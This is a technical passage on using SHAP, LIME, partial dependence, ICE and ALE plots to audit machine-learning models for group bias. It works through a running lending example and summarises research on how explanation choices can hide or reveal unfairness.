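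A dishonest developer could also choose the background to hide bias. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Laberge and colleagues, called Fool SHAP, that selects background records to reduce the attribution of a protected feature, such as race, while keeping the sample close to the original data. An auditor should therefore draw the background independently instead of accepting the developer's.

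### Filling in correlated features

The calculations so far used marginal SHAP. It fills in unknown features from the whole background, regardless of the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in only from cases that match the known features. In symbols, where x_S stands for the known values and X for a random record, the two value functions are

- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

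They agree if the features are independent. In the lending data, they aren't, because irregular income is much more common in group B.

If the analyst includes the group in an explanation of the pooled model, which never uses it, marginal SHAP attributes the full +12.7 points to irregular income and zero to the group. Under conditional SHAP, first learning that someone belongs to group B raises the expected prediction from 13.8% to 23.2%, the group's average, and learning their income then adds 3.3 points. If income comes first, it adds 12.7 points and the group adds nothing. Conditional SHAP averages the two orders, attributing +8.0 points to income and +4.7 to the unused group feature.

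Researchers disagree about which version is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but suggested marginal ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averages are the correct choice. In their view, an explanation of the model should measure what happens when someone sets its inputs, and setting one input doesn't change the others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), however, notes that changing one thing in the real world may change another, and it cites an argument that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly correlated. It proposes a version that uses causal knowledge to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features.

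Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, suggest that the choice depends on the audience. They imagine a court that uses a model to predict reoffending from past convictions alone, in a population where convictions are correlated with race. A defendant who asks how the model works should see an attribution of zero for race. For a hospital model that predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone, they would give obesity some credit, because losing weight might lower a patient's heart rate and so the predicted risk. They also split each conditional attribution into a direct part and a part that comes through correlated features. In the pooled lending model, all 4.7 points for the group belong to the second part.

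A marginal attribution of zero shows only that the model doesn't use the feature directly. Michiels and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the zero for race shows the absence of racial bias in the court's model. The pooled lending model also has a marginal attribution of zero for the group, yet it overstates the risk of seasonal workers. The conditional attribution of 4.7 points shows that group B tends to get higher predictions, but no attribution can show whether those predictions are wrong. The hospital example has a weakness too, since a correlation between obesity and heart rate doesn't establish that losing weight would help.

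Most users get the marginal version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that it dominates recent research and that the most common software uses it. However, the label "SHAP" doesn't always mean the marginal version. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) still defines SHAP with the conditional value function.

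Each version has a practical weakness when data is skewed. Conditional SHAP needs enough matching records to estimate each average. The lender has 100 seasonal workers with regular income, and matching on one more feature with ten equally common values would leave about ten records for each combination. Marginal SHAP avoids this problem but may combine values that rarely or never occur together, so its attributions may depend on predictions for unrealistic cases. Hwang and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness. The attack uses a model that is unfair on real records but appears fair on other inputs.

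### Probability or log-odds

An analyst can explain a classifier's predicted probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Ribeiro and colleagues apply LIME to probabilities. For classifiers with several classes, Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the raw scores that the model later converts into probabilities. Attributions on different scales are not directly comparable.

In the lending example, the choice of scale changes only the units, because the group-aware model has only two possible predictions. The attributions become +0.51 for irregular income and −0.77 for group B, in the same proportion as before. When predictions vary more, the choice can also reverse the sign of the attributions' sum. Suppose half the background records have a predicted risk of 1% and half have 50%, and an applicant has a predicted risk of 12%. The average probability is 25.5%, so the applicant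 is below average and the attributions add up to −13.5 points. The average log-odds is −2.30, which corresponds to a risk of only 9.1%. The applicant's log-odds of −1.99 is above that average, so the attributions add up to +0.31.

Log-odds also need care when an outcome is rare. An attribution of +1 raises a predicted risk from 1% to 2.7%, or from 50% to 73%. In a dataset with few positive cases, a feature can have a large attribution in log-odds and barely change anyone's predicted risk. Probabilities are easier to relate to the lender's cut-off of 20%, while log-odds are the scale on which many classifiers combine evidence.

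### Bins and categories

How a feature is recorded also affects its attribution. Garreau and von Luxburg generated features with values spread evenly between −10 and 10, then used LIME to explain a linear model's prediction for a case near the middle of each range. With four bins per feature, LIME gave clearly non-zero coefficients. With five, nearly all of them fell to about zero, although the model was the same, because the case was now in the middle bin of every feature and the effects of the higher and lower bins cancelled out. LIME also gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two cases that share all their bins, but it may give very different explanations to two almost identical people on either side of a bin boundary.

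Hwang and colleagues tested how such choices affect SHAP, using US census data from Virginia. In one set of experiments, they grouped ages into bins, retrained an income model on the binned data and computed new attributions. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. If age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Part of this change is real, because a model can't use binned ages as precisely as exact ones.

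In a second set of experiments, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. In one case, they divided age into 12 equal intervals and replaced each person's age with the median of their interval. For one person, the attribution of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. The researchers also searched for interval boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible. At least 88% of the resulting explanations still added up to the model's original decision. In a model of public health insurance coverage, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the attribution of race almost to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched the decision.

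Agreement with the final decision is therefore a weak test of an explanation. An auditor who receives only the developer's processed data may miss a feature that strongly affects the model. Hwang and colleagues recommend auditing these data-processing choices as well as the model. The auditor can also ask for the raw records and the code that prepares them, then repeat the explanation with the model's original inputs.

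Analysts often merge small groups into a single "other" category. If the lender combined seasonal workers with a larger group of borrowers, the model and its attributions could no longer distinguish the two groups. SHAP may also divide the credit for a feature such as race or occupation, because many models store it as a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each category. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of these columns to get the total for the feature.

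### When removing a feature biases the prediction

Both methods assume that removing a feature takes away its information without otherwise affecting the prediction. Removing a feature from an image or text often means replacing it with a placeholder, such as a black patch or a special word. Such inputs may never have appeared in the training data, and they can push the model's predictions towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this problem, known as missingness bias.

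In the main example, a classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changed its answer to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" appeared across many scans, even when the central areas, where tumours were most likely, stayed uncovered.

Blacking out patches of an image can create false evidence in an attribution. If blacking out each patch lowers the predicted probability of a tumour, every patch seems to support the diagnosis, even empty background. An auditor might conclude that the model had learned a spurious signal from its training data, when the black patches had caused the effect.

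Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after they remove random features. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are the same. If a model predicts "healthy" for 50% of complete scans and 90% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. This check doesn't require true labels, so an auditor can run it before computing any attributions.

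They also propose a correction called MCal, which leaves the original model unchanged and applies a linear adjustment to its output scores. MCal fits this adjustment on pairs of complete and masked inputs, to make the prediction for the masked input match the model's prediction for the complete one. They recommend a separate adjustment for each proportion of missing features, because the bias changes with that proportion.

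In tests on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than methods that need more computation, although retraining the model on masked inputs worked better for the brain scans. After MCal's correction, the brain scan features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were also better at preserving the model's original prediction by themselves.

The problem also affects tabular data. When the researchers replaced missing values with the feature's average, the predictions still shifted. In two of the three tabular datasets, using the model's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse. For tables, SHAP usually fills in values from real background records, which avoids artificial placeholders but can still produce unrealistic combinations.

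MCal corrects only the distortion that removing features causes. Its target is the model's prediction for the complete input, so if skewed training data has made that prediction wrong, the corrected model will reproduce the error.

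## Comparing attributions between groups

An attribution explains one person's prediction. To learn how a model handles a whole group, an auditor usually averages each feature's attributions within each group and compares the averages. The comparison can mislead if the explanations match the model's behavior more closely for one group than for another, so the auditor should check for that first.

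### Checking the explanations in each group

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the model's own predictions. LIME's fidelity is easy to measure, because its linear model makes a prediction of its own. Suppose the lender applies LIME to the group-aware model, with the default kernel width and the same sampling as before:

| Borrower | Group-aware model | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|
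| A, irregular | 30% | 29.5% |
| A, regular | 10% | 10.1% |
| B, irregular | 10% | 23.1% |
| B, regular | 10% | 6.7% |

LIME's predictions differ from the model's by an average of 0.2 percentage points in group A and 11.2 points in group B. The average difference across all borrowers is 0.8 points, so an overall fidelity score would hide the large error in group B. The group-aware model's average prediction is 4 points lower for group B than for group A, but LIME's average prediction is 5.9 points higher for group B, so LIME's errors reverse the disparity.

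Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The disparities in the explanations and in the model differ by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. In the lending example, that difference is 9.9 points.

They also measured fidelity, the share of cases that the explanation and the model classify alike, on four real datasets. LIME's fidelity for the group where it was lowest was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below its average. The largest shortfall came from a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, with the students split into five racial groups. For a neural network that predicted income, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. With logistic regression,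 the difference was 2.4 points, possibly because a linear explanation matches such a model more easily.

SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature. This is only modestly reassuring, because SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction by construction, whether or not they are useful for understanding each feature. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, as analysts often do to make explanations easier to read.

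The researchers' attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. For neural networks, they reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets by giving extra weight to the cases that a first version of LIME's linear model had misclassified. They also tested small decision trees that imitate the whole model at once, but balancing the groups in the trees' training data did not reliably reduce the gaps. The gaps seem to come partly from features that reveal group membership. When the researchers used only ten hospital features that carried little information about a patient's sex, the gaps in classification for such imitation models fell to 0.6 points or less.

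Balanced training data may not remove differences in explanation quality between groups. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five language models. One dataset contained 1,610 pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words such as "she" and "he". All six methods could produce explanations that differed significantly by gender in faithfulness, stability and complexity. The differences persisted in models trained on deliberately unbiased text, so Dhaini and colleagues attribute them mainly to the explanation methods.

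### Dividing a gap among features

SHAP's attributions add up for every person, so they also add up for groups. For a model with M features,

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φ_M(x),

where φ₀ is the average prediction over the background data and φᵢ(x) is the attribution of feature i for person x. The auditor averages both sides over group B, does the same for group A, and subtracts. The reference φ₀ is the same for everyone, so it cancels:

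mean_B(f) − mean_A(f) = Σ [ mean_B(φᵢ) − mean_A(φᵢ) ].

The gap between the groups' average predictions is therefore the sum of the gaps in each feature's average attribution. Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, presents this decomposition in the SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*.

In the pooled lending model, irregular income has an attribution of +12.7 points and regular income −3.8 points, whichever group the borrower belongs to. The averages are:

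- Group A: 0.2 × 12.7 − 0.8 × 3.8 = −0.5 points
- Group B: 0.8 × 12.7 − 0.2 × 3.8 = +9.4 points

The 9.9-point difference is the whole gap between the average predictions of 23.2% and 13.3%. It arises because irregular income is four times as common in group B, not because the model uses income differently there.

The calculation works only if both groups are explained against the same background data. If the lender explained each group against its own members, the average attributions in each group would add up to zero and the comparison would not show the gap. The calculation also requires signed attributions. Many SHAP summaries instead report the average absolute value of a feature's attributions. For income, that is 5.6 points in group A and 10.9 in group B, and the difference between these averages has no simple relation to the gap in predictions.

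The group-aware model, with all 10,000 records as background, gives a less obvious result:

| Average attribution | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.3 points | +5.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Group | +0.5 points | −9.5 points | −10.0 points |
| Total | +0.2 points | −3.8 points | −4.0 points |

Every prediction behind this table is correct, yet income appears to raise group B's risk by 6 points relative to group A's. This difference, like the single seasonal worker's +7.6 points, comes from the ordering in which SHAP adds income before the group. In this example, changing the mix of the two groups in the background changes the attributions for individual borrowers but not the last column.

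Averages over small groups are also noisy. In a sample of 20 seasonal workers, income's average attribution in the pooled model would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could easily come out as 8 or 11 points instead of 9.4.

### Where known biases appear in the decomposition

To see what the decomposition can detect, the SHAP tutorial simulates 10,000 credit applicants, about half of them women. Four hidden qualities, such as income stability and spending restraint, determine who defaults. The model sees only four imperfect signs of them: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex has no effect on true default, so any gap between men and women must come from an error in the data or the model. The tutorial then adds errors one at a time:

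| Scenario | Error in the data | Gap in predicted risk | Features responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | None |
| B | Women's income too low | Women higher | Reported income |
| C | Too few late payments for women | Women lower | Late payments |
| D | Too few defaults for women | None | None |
| E | As D, with a shopping score correlated with sex as an extra input | Women lower | Shopping score |
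| F | As E, with women's job history too short | None measurable | Shopping score lowers women's risk, job history raises it |
| G | As F, with sex as an extra input | Larger than in F | Sex lowers women's risk, job history raises it |

The method succeeds most clearly in scenarios B and C, where the decomposition points to the misreported feature, while the overall gap shows only that something is wrong. The decomposition can also be more sensitive than the overall gap because it separates the affected feature from random variation in the others.

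In scenario D the labels are wrong, but neither the total nor any feature shows it. The simulation lowers women's recorded default rate from 40% to 30%, and none of the four inputs reveals an applicant's sex. The model therefore spreads the error over everyone and predicts an average of about 35% for both sexes, when the true rate is 40%. An audit against the recorded labels would wrongly suggest that the model overstates women's risk, because 35% is more than the recorded 30%.

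In scenario E, the model can use the shopping score to apply the wrong labels specifically to women. The score itself is accurate, so changing it would not correct the labels. In scenario F, the two errors cancel on average but not for individuals. A woman with a low shopping score is still harmed by the error in job history and gets little of the offsetting benefit.

Scenario G is a test to distinguish the two kinds of error by including sex as a model input. The model can then reproduce the biased labels without the shopping score. All of the gap attributed to the shopping score moves to sex, while the gap attributed to job history stays the same. The tutorial concludes that the labels caused the gap that moved and a misreported feature caused the gap that remained.

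This inference depends on conditions that hold in the simulation but may fail elsewhere. Adding group as a feature to the pooled lending model, which makes it the group-aware model, lowers income's share of the gap from +9.9 to +6.0 points and gives group a share of −10.0 points. By the rule from scenario G, the lender would suspect biased labels, but all its labels are correct. The group feature has picked up a real difference in how income relates to default. The simulated model also uses trees with a single split each, so its features cannot interact and each attribution reflects only one feature's effect. In the group-aware model, income and group do interact, and SHAP divides their joint effect between them.

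According to the tutorial, a more basic limit is that attributions alone cannot distinguish a reporting error from a real difference in income. In scenario B, the simulation gives men and women the same incomes, but if women really earned less, the decomposition would look the same, with reported income accounting for the gap. A reporting error calls for better data, whereas a real difference raises the question of how a lender should respond to it.

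Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, observed scenario G in reverse with real data. They trained a model to predict which people earned more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty that stopped it from using sex. The attribution of sex fell to zero, but the new model agreed with the old one on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap in predictions between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attribution had shifted to marital status and family relationship. A developer can thus hide the role of a single feature, but the sum of the gaps across features falls only if the gap in predictions does.

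Cancelling effects are common after a developer has corrected a model for fairness. In Begley and colleagues' corrected income model, sex and family relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) compared SHAP rankings before and after such corrections on two medical datasets and one of criminal defendants. The corrections could change the order of the features considerably, sometimes in different ways for Black people and others. One neural network for detecting urinary infections in children met the fairness constraint by flagging almost nobody, and the share of infections it found dropped from 53% to 1%. An auditor should therefore also check the model's performance before treating new attributions as an improvement.

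### Attributing errors instead of predictions

None of these decompositions uses the true outcomes. An auditor who has those outcomes can attribute the model's error to its features to learn which ones make predictions better or worse for each group.

Take the squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. Without any information about income, the pooled model would predict the average of 13.8% for everyone. With income, it predicts 10% or 26.5%. The change in average squared error is income's contribution. The table compares the original lender with the one introduced earlier whose borrowers with irregular income default at a rate of 26.5% in both groups:

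| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution of income, both lenders | −0.5 points | +9.4 points |
| Change in squared error, original lender | −0.006 | +0.020 |
| Change in squared error, lender with equal default rates | −0.004 | −0.013 |

The two lenders have identical attributions for the predictions but different attributions for the errors. At the lender with equal default rates, knowing income improves the predictions for both groups, while at the original lender it improves them for group A and makes them worse for group B. Averaged over all borrowers, income reduces the error by about 0.005 at both lenders, so the auditor has to split the result by group to see the harm to group B.

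The comparison depends on the choice of error measure. Begley and colleagues attribute the probability that the model gives to the true outcome. They call its average the expected accuracy, because it is the accuracy of a classifier that picks its answers at random according to the predicted probabilities. This measure rewards confidence as well as correctness. At the lender with equal default rates, income makes every predicted risk correct but lowers group B's expected accuracy from 69.4% to 65.2%, because a risk of 26.5% is less certain than one of 13.8%. Squared error avoids this problem because its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true rate.

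Auditors can also divide a gap in error rates among features. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) do this for the true positive rate and test whether each feature's share could be due to chance. Their classifier used age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status to predict who earned more than $50,000. The share of high earners it identified was about 24 percentage points higher among men than among women. Age accounted for about 22 points of the gap and working hours for 14. Marital status narrowed it by 15 points, and the 3 points for education were not statistically significant.

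Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues had earlier identified marital status as the main source of the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried four alternatives to the Shapley value that divide credit by different rules. Age and working hours widened the gap under every rule, but marital status had no significant effect under one of them, so the results for age and hours depend less on the method. The test data contained only 501 high-earning women, compared with 2,862 high-earning men, so the estimates for women were much less certain.

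A performance gap between groups may arise because the groups have different features or because the same features lead to different outcomes. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, separate these two sources and then divide each one's contribution to the gap among the variables. Their example is a model trained on all hospital patients that performs worse on patients with heart failure, but the same reasoning applies to the lender.

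With a cut-off of 20%, the pooled model leads to a wrong decision for 22% of group A and 74% of group B. If group A kept its own default rates but had group B's incomes, its figure would be 58%. The difference in incomes therefore accounts for 36 of the 52 percentage points, and the difference in default rates at the same income accounts for the other 16.

The larger part is not evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong. Even when the 30% prediction is correct, a lender with this cut-off refuses the 70% of irregular earners in group A who would have repaid. The 16 points come from applying group A's pattern to people who don't follow it. Feng and colleagues note that developers usually address a difference in features by reweighting the training data, and a difference in outcomes by collecting data from the affected group and adjusting the model to it. When one variable explains much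 of the difference in outcomes, the cause may be a real difference between the groups, measurement error, a different definition of the outcome or a missing predictor.

### Searching for subgroups with unusual attributions

The comparisons so far assume that the auditor knows which groups to compare. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for subgroups in which a feature's role differs from its role in the data as a whole. They use an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which schools steer bright pupils in the majority towards finance and bright pupils in a small minority towards mathematics. A model that looks for finance students would find most of the talented pupils but miss those in the minority, because studying finance is a sign of talent only in the majority.

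For a feature i and a subgroup g, the average feature importance disparity is

| mean_g(φᵢ) − mean_all(φᵢ) |,

the distance between the feature's average attribution in the subgroup and its average over everyone. In the pooled lending model, income has a disparity of 9.4 points in group B and 0.5 in group A.

Comparing every subgroup is difficult because there are so many. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 59,048 subgroups if each characteristic can be required, excluded or ignored. Chang and colleagues avoid checking them all by turning the search into a series of classification problems. Their algorithm weights each record by its attribution for the chosen feature, then looks for a rule that picks out records with high attributions using only protected characteristics, such as race and age. After each round, it adjusts a penalty that keeps the subgroup within a chosen range of sizes.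 A second run looks for low attributions. The rules can also use continuous characteristics, so the auditor doesn't need to divide age into bands.

The researchers applied the search to data on school performance, bank marketing, reoffending and US incomes, using LIME, SHAP and two other measures of importance. They looked for subgroups that made up between 1% and 25% of the data and measured the disparities on records held back from the search. Every combination of dataset and method produced a subgroup with a large disparity. In about half the cases, rules that combined several characteristics found a larger disparity than any single characteristic. In the income data, LIME's average attribution for age was 225 times as large in one subgroup as in the whole population. That ratio overstates the disparity because the population average was close to zero, and positive and negative attributions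 can cancel. The difference between the two averages is a better guide.

In the reoffending data, the number of prior offences mattered much more in a subgroup of mostly Native American and African American men, which made up about 9% of the training records. The model's accuracy was about one percentage point lower for this subgroup than overall, and its false positive rate was about one point higher. When the researchers trained a separate model for the subgroup, accuracy rose by 7% and the false positive rate fell by 7.5%. They suggest investigating whether the police treat these men differently, which could distort both the count of prior offences and the record of who reoffends.

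Subgroups with large disparities also tended to differ from the population on standard fairness measures, though not always for the worse. Chang and colleagues present the method as a way to decide where to investigate, not as proof of bias, partly because a disparity may only reflect a correlation between the feature and the protected characteristics. In the lending example, income's disparity of 9.4 points in group B comes entirely from the number of people with irregular income, and it is just as large at the lender whose predictions are right.

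### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average attribution for a feature while their individual attributions differ. A feature might raise the predicted risk by 5 points for half of one group, lower it by 5 points for the other half, and have no effect on anyone in the second group. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the groups' full distributions of attributions.

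Their test divides the data into three parts. The developer trains the original model on the first part, unless that model already exists. The auditor computes SHAP values for the second part and trains another classifier, called an inspector, to guess each person's group from those values alone. The auditor then uses the third part to measure how well the inspector guesses. If the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the inspector's AUROC should be 0.5, and a statistical test shows whether the result is higher than chance would explain. The inspector's coefficients indicate which features distinguish the groups.

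Mougan and colleagues prove that equal distributions of attributions guarantee equal distributions of predictions, but not the other way round. In one of their examples, a model adds two features together. One group has low values of the first feature and high values of the second, and the other group has the reverse, so the predictions have the same distribution although the features contribute in opposite ways. On US income data, inspectors that used attributions distinguished racial groups better than inspectors that used only predictions. Education contributed much more to the difference than working hours did.

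They also simulated a feature that was correlated with group membership but irrelevant to the outcome. An inspector given the raw features raised a false alarm, while one given the attributions stayed near 0.5 because the model barely used that feature.

A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence that the groups' attributions are similar than a high result is that they differ. The main experiments used logistic regression as the inspector, which mostly detects differences in averages. It would miss a feature that raises the scores of half a group by 5 points and lowers the other half's by the same amount. Detecting such patterns requires a more flexible inspector and enough records to train it.

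Mougan and colleagues describe equal distributions of attributions as equal treatment, but a model can fail their test even if many people would say it treats borrowers equally. The pooled lending model gives every borrower with the same income the same prediction and the same attribution. The inspector would still reach an AUROC of 0.80, and the model would fail the test, only because the groups' incomes differ.

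A newer test by Wang, Huang and Yao, which Popoola and Sheppard describe in their survey, avoids this by matching similar people from the two groups before comparing their attributions. It then uses a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the group labels to see how large a difference would arise by chance. On eight datasets, the researchers found that fair outcomes and matching explanations are independent, so a model can have both, either one alone, or neither.

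Matching removes the effect of different incomes, but in the lending example it gives the wrong verdict on both models. The pooled model passes because its attributions are identical in the two groups among borrowers with the same income, even though it predicts more than double the true risk for most seasonal workers. The group-aware model fails because its attributions differ between the groups. For irregular income, they are +15.3 points for income and +0.9 for the group in group A, compared with +7.6 and −11.4 in group B. These differences make its predictions correct.

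*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) builds the comparison into training, so that the model learns matching explanations across groups for people with the same recorded outcome. This accounts for outcomes but still assumes that the features should work the same way for everyone. Among borrowers who repaid, the group-aware model's average attribution for income is −1.0 points in group A and +5.7 in group B. A lender that trained its model to remove this difference would lose some of the correct predictions that the group feature made possible.

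## Drawing and reading partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how a model responds to a feature across its whole range, which an attribution doesn't show directly because it explains one prediction at a time. An expert can look along the curve for anything strange, such as a predicted risk that falls where it should rise according to medical knowledge. A strange shape can come from skewed training data, from the way the analyst drew the plot, or from chance.

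### Computing the curve

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the PDP as a way to examine any model, whatever its internal structure. For each value in a grid, the analyst gives that value to every record and averages the model's predictions. In symbols, the height of the curve at value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, xᵢ,rest),

where f is the model, n is the number of records and xᵢ,rest stands for the other features of record i. A feature with a few categories gives a bar for each category instead of a curve. An analyst can also set two features at once and plot the averages as a surface.

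With 10,000 loans and a grid of 50 values, a single plot takes 500,000 predictions. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives an exact method for models built from decision trees that can be up to 100,000 times faster than the standard software on large datasets. This speed also lets an analyst plot every value at which the model's prediction can change. A coarse grid may miss narrow jumps, which are among the things an auditor wants to see.

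Averaging the predictions for the people who already have each value would be simpler, but like conditional SHAP, it would attribute to the feature the effects of everything correlated with it. A PDP avoids this. The pooled model never receives group membership as an input, so the PDP for group membership is correctly flat at 13.8%.

Friedman shows that a PDP fully describes a feature's role when the model either adds the feature's effect to the effect of everything else or multiplies the two. In other models, the feature's effect depends on a person's other features, and the plot shows only an average of those effects.

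### What the average hides

The lender's two models have similar PDPs for income. In this table, each cell gives the value for regular income followed by the value for irregular income:

| Records included | Pooled model's PDP | Group-aware model's PDP | Actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 10%, 26.5% | 10%, 29% | 10%, 26.5% |
| Group A | 10%, 26.5% | 10%, 30% | 10%, 30% |
| Group B | 10%, 26.5% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |

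In the first row, the two models differ by only 2.5 percentage points, although the pooled model overstates the risk of most seasonal workers by 16.5 points. Comparing that row with the actual overall default rates is even more misleading, because the pooled model matches them exactly and the group-aware model doesn't, so an auditor who chose the model with the better fit would choose the wrong one. The group-aware model doesn't match because the PDP assigns irregular income to all borrowers, 95% of whom belong to group A, whereas group A makes up 83% of the borrowers who really have irregular income.

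A small group can hardly move the curve. Even if irregular income cut the group-aware model's prediction for seasonal workers to zero, the PDP would still rise to 28.5%.

The usual remedy is to draw the separate curves behind the average. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The curve for record i is

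ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, xᵢ,rest),

and the PDP is the average of all the ICE curves. In the group-aware model, the 9,500 curves for group A rise from 10% to 30%, and the 500 curves for group B stay flat at 10%. Colouring the curves by group makes the split obvious.

In the pooled model, all 10,000 curves lie on top of one another because the model never learned that the relationship between income and repayment is different for seasonal workers. ICE curves can therefore reveal a difference between groups only if the model has learned it. Here, the model whose curves differ between groups is the accurate one. To find the pooled model's error, the auditor has to compare its curve for group B with that group's repayment records, as in the last row of the table.

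ICE curves are most useful when a feature's effects on different records cancel out. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that falls by 5 for each unit of a feature in half of the records and rises by 5 in the other half. The average slope is zero, so the PDP was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed a cross. They found the same pattern in a trial that compared an antidepressant with cognitive therapy in 156 patients. The PDP for treatment was flat, but switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted depression scores by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

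If a PDP is flat for a feature that experts consider important, the auditor should look at the ICE curves before concluding that the model ignores it. The same caution applies to rankings that measure a feature's importance by how much its PDP varies. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, suggest calculating the standard deviation of each ICE curve and averaging the results. For the simulated feature with slopes of −5 and +5 over a range from −1 to 1, this average is about 2.9, while the standard deviation of the PDP is zero.

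When ICE curves start at very different heights, their slopes are hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues solve this by subtracting each curve's starting value, so all the curves begin at zero. They also plot the slope of each curve, which shows where in the feature's range the effects differ.

*VINE* (2019) points out that with thousands of records, the curves cover one another. Analysts can plot a random sample instead, but it may miss a rare group, as a small background sample for SHAP may. They can avoid this by drawing the same number of curves from each group or by plotting a separate PDP for each group.

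### Combinations that the data don't contain

A PDP gives every record every value in the grid, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Suppose the lender also records each borrower's income and loan size, and nobody who earns $20,000 a year has a $200,000 loan. The PDP at an income of $20,000 still includes predictions for people with $200,000 loans. The model had no such records to learn from, so it is extrapolating, and its predictions there can be very wrong without reducing its accuracy on real applicants.

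Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows how badly this can distort a PDP. The test data had 200 records with two features, x₁ and x₂, that were nearly equal in every record, and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². The PDP of a decision tree was much too high at low values of x₁ because it averaged in predictions for cases with low x₁ and high x₂, which never occurred in the data. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained 50 neural networks, each on a new sample. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, close to the most any model could explain, but many of their PDPs were still too inaccurate to be useful.

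Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which asks the model only about small changes to real records:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of records.
2. For each record in an interval, get the model's prediction with the feature at the top of the interval and again with it at the bottom, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
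4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its average over the records is zero.

The formula, before the shift, is

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ,rest) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,rest) ].

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum covers the nₖ records in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ.

Suppose the lender divides incomes into three intervals with boundaries at $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. Moving borrowers across the first interval lowers their predicted risk by 3 points on average, moving them across the second lowers it by 2, and moving them across the third has no effect. The unshifted curve takes the values 0, −3, −5 and −5 at the four boundaries. The average for the first interval comes only from people who earn between $20,000 and $30,000, so the model never predicts the risk of a low earner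 with a high earner's loan.

Taking differences also prevents other features from distorting the curve. A borrower's loan is the same in both predictions, so if the model adds the effects of loan and income, the loan's effect cancels out. In Apley's tests, the ALE curves were close to the true effects for all 50 networks.

ALE is also faster, since it needs only two predictions per record, however many intervals there are. Apley compared the methods on a model of income trained on 30,162 census records. Each ALE plot took about 9 seconds and each PDP about 9 minutes. The two kinds of plot were nearly identical, so correlated features don't always spoil a PDP. Drawing an ALE plot alongside a PDP takes little extra time, and if the two agree, extrapolation has probably not changed the curve much.

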